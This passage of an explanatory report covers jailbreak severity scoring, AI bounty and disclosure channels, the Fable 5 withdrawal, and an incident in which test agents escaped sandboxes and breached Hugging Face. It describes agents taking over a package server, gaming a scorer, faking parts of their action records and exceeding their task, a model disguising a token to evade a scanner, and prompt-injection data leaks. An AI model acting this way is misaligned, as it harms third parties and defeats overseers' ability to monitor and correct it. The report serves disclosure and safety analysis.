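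Comparing a model only with its rivals also gives developers no reason to fix a dangerous ability that all their models share. Each model provides almost no uplift over the others, although together they may have made an attack much easier than it was a few years earlier. The developer should therefore also say how the result compares with tools that don't use AI.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

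In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

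| Axis | Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools do the same | Significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different attacks does it help with? | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
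| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or kept confidential | Already public |

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. In the examples from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a harmless database attack example of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

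If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another unfixed problem. It is unclear whether they could also raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero.

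Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases assume that a jailbroken model finds it that month and that no other tool or model could have. The capability gain is large, so the grader goes on to the other axes and reaches a more severe rating.

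In the third case, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, even if the jailbreak works on the first try and is widely shared on social media. The tools available to attackers have changed, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes the same difficulty in setting thresholds for cyber risk, because an ability that is advanced today may be commonplace later.

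A careful tester might demonstrate a jailbreak on Log4Shell because finding that flaw now does no harm. Under the rule, the result would score zero, although the same technique might get the model to find a flaw that nobody knows about. To show a capability gain, the tester needs a task that existing tools fail at. One fairly safe option is a private test program with planted flaws that ordinary scanners and older models have already missed. Repeating the test on several kinds of flaw would also provide evidence of breadth.

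Discoverability raises a similar issue. A technique scores zero on that axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if the reporter posts it online. This makes sense as a measure of urgency, since a public jailbreak needs a faster response. But a confidential finding starts with a lower score, so a tester who wants it taken seriously should probably concentrate on the first two axes.

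Resilient Cyber's two broader criticisms are that the scale ignores what the model is connected to and that the companies whose models are being rated own the scale. The same jailbreak gets the same rating in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the draft but point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and that admitting to a serious one hurts their reputation. The ban on lowering a calculated level only partly solves this, because the company can still give each axis a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let reporters appeal to an independent expert.

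Other scales treat rival models differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, describes a score out of ten. The share of vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models affected for 15%, the range of subjects for 30% and the danger of the outputs for 30%. A jailbreak that works on models from all five vendors tested therefore scores two points more than one that works on a single vendor's, before counting individual models. On Anthropic's scale, evidence that other companies' models can already do the same thing reduces the capability gain. A flaw common to the whole industry could therefore look urgent on 0DIN's scale and unimportant on Anthropic's.

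### What bounty programmes accept

The three programmes below differ in both the problems they accept and the proof they ask for.

| Programme | Problems it covers | Evidence it asks for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked user data, harmful actions by agents | Consistent reproduction, at least half the time for hijacked agents | Jailbreaks with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
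| Google AI bounty | Rogue actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | A flaw the reporter has verified, with a clear threat in plain language | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
| Anthropic security bounty | Security vulnerabilities | A working proof of concept | Theoretical reports from scanners or AI systems |

Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI offers up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them. Google pays up to $30,000 for a single issue, and Microsoft also has an AI bounty.

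Anthropic runs one programme for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request. A tester reporting to that programme needs to show that the technique works on many different requests, since 40 successes with one prompt would not establish that it is universal. Through a separate programme, Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but not of tricks that only make the model reveal Anthropic's instructions.

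The painkiller finding would probably not qualify for any of these programmes, even with 80 logged attempts and a comparison condition. No agent took an action, no data leaked and nobody bypassed a safeguard. The harm was in the answer itself. Google treats that as a content problem and sends such reports to other channels, and OpenAI has a separate form for reporting content.

### The FLARE-AI form

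Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI partly for findings that fit no single programme. This open-source form accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

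The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reporters do not have to give contact details. Optional fields can bring the total to 30 questions. Other forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the one run by MITRE, a US research organisation that tracks attacks on AI systems.

Most of the information that would make the painkiller report checkable goes in optional fields, so a report could fill every required field and still contain only a single alarming answer. The optional fields cover reproduction steps, session identifiers, statistics on how often the problem occurs, evidence files and the policy the behaviour may violate. Longpre and colleagues list no field for a comparison condition, so the tester would have to put the 2-in-40 result in the description or an attachment.

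Longpre and colleagues chose this arrangement because people who report flaws wanted a short form and the companies receiving them wanted more detail. Security researchers warned that too many required questions would discourage people from reporting. Some of them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer.

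Reporters also state on the form whether they have made the flaw public or plan to. Companies and coordinators said they needed this information to decide what to handle first, but only two of the twelve existing systems collected it: Google's and the one at CERT, the US coordination centre. FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. When it was released in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Reports to other organisations had to be sent separately, which the reporter could do by downloading the finished report.

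## Getting the finding to someone who can act

A complete report achieves nothing if it goes to an unmonitored inbox or to someone who can't change the product. According to Longpre in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, people who find AI flaws usually do one of three things: tell nobody because they don't know where to report, email a single company, or post on social media before someone else does.

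Many companies pay researchers who find ordinary security flaws and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules, a promise known as safe harbour. Testing a model for harmful answers, by contrast, breaks developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that safe harbour may not cover it, because security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

### Where an outsider can send a report

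The table describes common practice, and individual developers differ.

| Route | Who reads it | What it leaves out | Secrecy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security inbox | The developer's security staff | Most problems with model behaviour | Silence until the developer agrees to publication | Staff redirect the reporter or stop replying |
| Public bounty | Often an outside triage firm first | Jailbreaks, at most developers | Usually silence until the developer agrees | The triage firm closes a valid report |
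| Private jailbreak bounty | The developer's own graders | Rejected applicants and most subjects | A non-disclosure agreement with no end date | The finder can't warn anyone else |
| Safety address | Seldom stated | Little, on paper | Usually none | An automated reply, then nothing |
| In-product report | Not stated | The method behind an answer | None | No acknowledgement or tracking |
| Personal contact | Someone on the relevant team | Finders who know nobody there | Whatever the two agree | The developer disputes the severity or delays |
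| Government body | Officials, sometimes with technical staff | No fixed limits | Officials decide | Officials ignore the finding or overreact |
| Coordination centre | Coordinators, then the affected companies | Companies that decline to take part | A temporary embargo | Companies don't engage |
| Press or public post | Everyone, including attackers | Nothing | None | The method spreads before a fix |

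Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. This is partly reasonable, because a bounty programme works best for a fault that one team can fix and close, and a jailbreak may have no single cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from just a few examples. Even where a fix does take years, it seems better to accept the report without promising a quick repair than to refuse it.

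Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or harmful, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened next. Google also has a form for legal complaints, where users explain why the content is unlawful in their country and Google warns that it may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe a method that works across many requests. A developer could still learn something from thousands of thumbs-down ratings, but one report of a serious technique would probably go unnoticed among them.

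Addresses for safety reports accept a wider range of problems. In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic invited people to report any model safety concern to such an address and asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Providing an address doesn't by itself commit the company to replying or meeting a deadline.

Personal contacts often get a report to the right team faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed such contacts to draw attention to findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and so has contacts that most researchers lack. Even so, developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

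### Three demonstrations that stalled

Under SpaceXAI's bounty programme, reports about model behaviour go to a safety address. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report the universal jailbreak described earlier, which had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. When Barton-Cooper's essay with Gleave came out in August 2026, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated response from SpaceXAI.

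The reason for the silence is unknown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may fear liability, since a written record of a risk could later help prove the company negligent. But an outsider couldn't distinguish this from an understaffed team. Fear of liability could also push a developer to respond, because the researcher keeps a dated copy of any report it ignores.

The security company PromptArmor did get replies, but none from OpenAI. It had found a data leak in the log viewer that OpenAI's business customers use to review conversations from their own apps. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a customer's AI assistant write an image link with private data in the address, the same kind of leak that Rehberger had reported in ChatGPT. Even if the customer's app blocked that answer, the log viewer would load the image and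 send the data to the attacker when one of the customer's employees opened the log.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | PromptArmor submits the report |
| 20 November | PromptArmor supplies steps to reproduce the attack |
| 24–26 November | PromptArmor answers questions on three consecutive days |
| 4 December | The triage firm Bugcrowd closes the report as not applicable |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI reopens it after PromptArmor publishes, and says a fix is under way |

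OpenAI had not seen the original report, because Bugcrowd sorted it first. Once staff read the public article, they confirmed the flaw. The demonstration therefore convinced the people responsible for the product, but only after 66 days in which they hadn't seen it. PromptArmor's explanation is that prompt injections are hard to fit into existing categories of vulnerability. Its timeline ends with the fix under way and doesn't record whether OpenAI finished it.

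A reporter can use the wording of a triage firm's rejection to decide what to do next. "Not applicable" means the firm judged the problem to be a kind the programme doesn't cover. More evidence of the same kind may not change that judgement, so the reporter would do better to ask which programme covers the problem or try a second route. OpenAI made this somewhat easier in March 2026, two months after the PromptArmor report reopened. Its own safety and security teams sort reports to the new safety bounty and can move them between programmes.

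Tenable reached OpenAI's staff directly, but its reports stalled later. On 10 December 2024 it emailed OpenAI about a way around url_safe, ChatGPT's check on image addresses, and OpenAI acknowledged the full report the same day. Thirteen days later Tenable wrote about its memory finding and got an automatic referral to Bugcrowd. Tenable explained that it could not use the platform, but OpenAI's support staff referred Tenable there twice more, once saying the bounty programme was the only way they could help. Another staff member then wrote that Tenable had the right address.

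OpenAI added another person to both conversations on 3 January 2025, and neither timeline records any later reply. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* lists six requests for updates, as many as Tenable sent about the memory finding. Both advisories listed no fix when Tenable published them and still list none, although Tenable may not have updated them. The best evidence of what happened afterwards is SecurityWeek's report that OpenAI had patched some of Tenable's findings.

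Tenable rated both flaws as medium severity, so OpenAI may have had more urgent work, but that explanation is hard to apply to instructions for a chemical weapon. All three cases come from researchers who had a reason to complain in public, so they don't show how often developers handle such reports well. They do show that a working demonstration can fail to prompt action because nobody with the power to act has considered it.

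### Secrecy agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI both run private bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they are not allowed to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic decides payments with an internal rubric based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

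OpenAI's biology programme, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and private and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme's secrecy terms cover prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

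There is a good case for some secrecy. A person who reads about an unfixed jailbreak can use it immediately, often with no technical skill. The method may also work on other companies' models, or on the developer's next one, so fixing one model doesn't make the method safe to publish. Later updates also can't retract dangerous instructions a model has already given. Anthropic has argued that researchers also need legitimate reporting channels that pay well, because otherwise some may sell their jailbreaks to criminals.

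These arguments justify hiding the prompts and the harmful answers, but they don't obviously justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, when the developer learned of it or how long the fix took. A researcher who signs an agreement covering all communications can't report that the developer did nothing, and it is unclear whether they may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, under its general policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to send separate reports to every AI company affected.

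Strict terms may also put off the people a programme most needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found largely critical comments about OpenAI's biology bounty on the technology forum Hacker News, including one from someone who worked on such problems but was reluctant to sign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, and telling governments and other affected developers sooner.

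### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted organisations could use because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards so that the public could use it, but both models were offline three days after its release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
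|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks reach an impasse |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
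| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, to read the report. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

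*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. The matter reached the government when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials told him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It isn't clear why Amazon ran the tests, though Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

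The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to remove both models because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), someone familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, but a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

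The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but unsettled, partly because it is far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

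Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the jailbreak was narrow. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed this by testing weaker models, as described earlier.

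The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. In an account that Rozenshtein quotes, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. The disagreement arose partly because Anthropic judged the answers Amazon had obtained, which were ordinary, while officials seem to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos.

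A narrow jailbreak could justify that worry if the same technique also unlocked abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic said it didn't. Amazon's test could not show whether it did, because much of the code used in the test contained flaws that were already public.

Moussouris objected that the model was doing what defenders need, and that Anthropic could not block the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. The objection is strong, but the behaviour can sometimes be harmful. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch.

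Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the eventual fix was a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was partly right about the drawbacks. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extremely strong.

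Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a public channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A serious finding that an outside researcher sends to Anthropic may now reach the government too.

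### What moved Anthropic

The order clearly caused the withdrawal. Anthropic had seen the demonstration and did not think it justified taking the model offline.

Anthropic trained a classifier for this one jailbreak technique and accepted more false alarms as a result, even though it had described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work. Its own draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. Anthropic most likely trained the classifier because it needed the government's agreement to bring its product back. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

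We can't be sure what Anthropic would have done without the order. The order came only three days after the release, so Anthropic had even less time to respond to Amazon. It might have added the technique to a routine update a few weeks later. Its public statements in June give little sign of such a plan, but companies don't announce every change they plan.

The demonstration still gave officials a specific reason to act, and it gave Anthropic's engineers a defined behaviour to block and to test the new classifier against. An argument that Fable 5's safeguards might have gaps would have provided neither. Anthropic had said at the release that it expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and the government had not objected to the launch.

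The government was also already suspicious of Anthropic. The Defense Department had fallen out with the company over limits on military use of its models. About two weeks before the order, officials had threatened export controls after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jassy had told Bessent that the concern applied to every frontier model, but the order named only Anthropic's. The same demonstration against a different company might have led to a quiet patch or no action.

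It isn't clear what finally satisfied the government. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts consider impossible at present. The officials settled for a classifier aimed at one technique and promises from Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

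Few outside researchers could have used Amazon's route. Jassy could speak to a cabinet secretary on the day the subject came up. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI involved a broader jailbreak and apparently a worse harm, but no person replied to it.

### Outside pressure and Anthropic's two channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the Fable 5 episode to explain a difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. The public cyber channel that opened after the withdrawal lets anyone send a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The weapons programme allows none of this without Anthropic's consent. They argue that if severity determined how open a channel was, the two risks would not be treated so differently. They conclude that the difference comes from outside pressure, since Anthropic badly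 needed to show that it could handle cyber findings well.

The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the cyber channel in the same post as the end of the export controls, and the channel covers only Fable 5, the model that had caused the trouble. Nothing comparable happened with chemical or biological weapons, and the programme covering those weapons stayed closed.

But severity might itself be a reason for secrecy. The owner of flawed software can fix it once the flaw is disclosed, and Anthropic holds that such disclosures usually help defenders more than attackers. People's vulnerability to a nerve agent can't be fixed in the same way. The weapons programme also pays researchers, while the cyber channel doesn't, and a company that pays for a finding may expect more control over it.

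Pressure therefore explains the timing of the cyber channel well, but it explains less of the secrecy around weapons, where a developer would have reason to be careful even under heavy pressure. Danger provides the least justification for the ban on discussing jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, at least when the discussion is general and leaves out the method. The argument is plausible but unproven, because there are only two programmes to compare, both at one company.

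### Deadlines and publication

In ordinary software security, a researcher typically gives the company a few months to fix a flaw and then publishes. The deadline matters because the company can't postpone it indefinitely. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to release details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. Those limits don't generally apply to reports that Anthropic receives. Its security bounty supports publication, but Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing until it confirms in writing that they may. A researcher who agrees to this gives up the option of publishing on a fixed date if Anthropic delays.

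Publication worked for PromptArmor after four rounds of follow-up had failed, but it also exposed a flaw that OpenAI had not fixed. The risk was probably acceptable because attackers already knew how to leak data through images. The article mainly revealed one more place where that technique worked, and OpenAI's customers could take precautions once they knew. Tenable could make a similar argument after more than ten weeks without a recorded fix.

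A universal jailbreak for weapons is different because publishing the method would give many people a new ability, and the potential victims could do nothing to protect themselves. A researcher can still set a deadline, but when it passes they should tell a government body or a coordination centre, which can press the developer without spreading the method. The Fable 5 case shows that officials may read a finding very differently from the person who made it, so the researcher should state plainly in the report both what the demonstration establishes and what it does not.

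The researcher can also publish only the date of the report, the type of harm and the developer's response. Barton-Cooper did this with SpaceXAI ten months after the original email. Readers learned that the company had left a serious report unanswered, but not how to repeat the jailbreak. Someone who had signed a confidentiality agreement covering all communications could not have done the same.

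Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of these decisions. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and give developers a limited time to fix it before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and no single vendor can indefinitely suppress a finding reported there. The FLARE-AI form can already send AI reports into that centre's process, but developers still choose whether to respond.

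## How warnings are acted on or lost inside a company

Even warnings from a developer's own staff can fail to reach anyone who will act on them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour in May, June and early July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it handled those warnings contributed to the breach.

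### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI was running the models as agents, which can write code, install software and use other tools without a person directing each step. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In many training and test runs, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. But they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a shared internal service with its own internet connection.

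On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and wrote their own, and two weeks later agents worked out how to make Artifactory send internet requests for them. The table is based mainly on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | Who knew | Who could stop the work | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
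| Late May | An agent was using a message board and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | Unclear | No recorded action |
| 27 June | Agents in a security test were exchanging messages and using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network | Staff responding to an alert | Unclear; on-call staff gave advice | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders and their leaders | Responders, and whoever approved the restart | Rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests |
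| 19–20 July | OpenAI's models had probably broken into Hugging Face | Responders, then senior executives | Responders and executives | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the activity in May or anyone the team told. On 26 May, agents also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to create a repository on the site. This was an incident rather than a near miss, because the agents used other people's accounts without permission, although OpenAI found no evidence linking it to the July breach. It isn't clear whether the team saw the token use.

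A monitoring tool raised the June alert after detecting a systematic search for open network connections. Responders traced the search to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. Because agents attack software as part of this test, hostile activity may have looked normal. The day before the alert, agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory, but responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

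Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally erased the messages. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand its importance.

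The leaders therefore treated the problem as a software flaw rather than as a group of models that searched for such flaws and shared what they found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet by a new route. They had a new message board later that day.

The restart was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. OpenAI had already interrupted the tests, so someone only had to make a case for waiting. A small, closely observed trial run might have exposed the new route within a day, although it might have taken longer to appear with fewer agents.

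Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored until after a new alert on 19 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

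### Containment and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut network access from its research sandboxes and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company had never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. By 23 July staff had shut down the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, but on 29 July staff found one more version still running.

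Broader measures followed in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI paused training partly because of the breach and partly because early results suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously capable of cyberattacks.

OpenAI also introduced a rule on how quickly staff must respond to alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it works in four steps:

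1. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's reasoning and the actions it took.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising.
4. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

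About an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines, so an hour would have been soon enough, but it might not be for faster agents.

In June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let such activity continue. The June responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required them to pause the test, provided someone had classed the alert as serious enough.

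Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI says that the system it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but by then OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. In June, an alert reached the right kind of people and the test still continued, so the duty to pause may matter more than the earlier warning.

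### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

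METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is much more complete than OpenAI's first announcement. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had initially said that they were trying to steal test answers.

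Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They could have used the cheat to get full marks without touching Hugging Face.

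Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, though OpenAI reports that some refused. The investigators found that agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. These fabrications were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they matter to anyone who relies on such records to decide whether an alert is serious.

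The investigation provides less information about the missed warnings. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training runs, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The public has only OpenAI's account of what the team did with its May observation and why on-call staff thought the June test could continue.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that a report written under those terms can't be called independent.

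That objection is too strong when applied to the findings about the agents. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and published details that embarrassed the company. A more practical weakness is that three people had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

### An earlier pause over a smaller breach

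On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach, it also described a case it had handled quite differently. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post the results of one test only on the company's Slack, but the task's public instructions said to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

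In another test, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later, openly stating that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI suspended staff access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

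Access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, so the pause came before the Hugging Face breach and probably within weeks of the missed warnings. The escape did little harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. So at least one part of OpenAI was willing to suspend a model after a minor escape.

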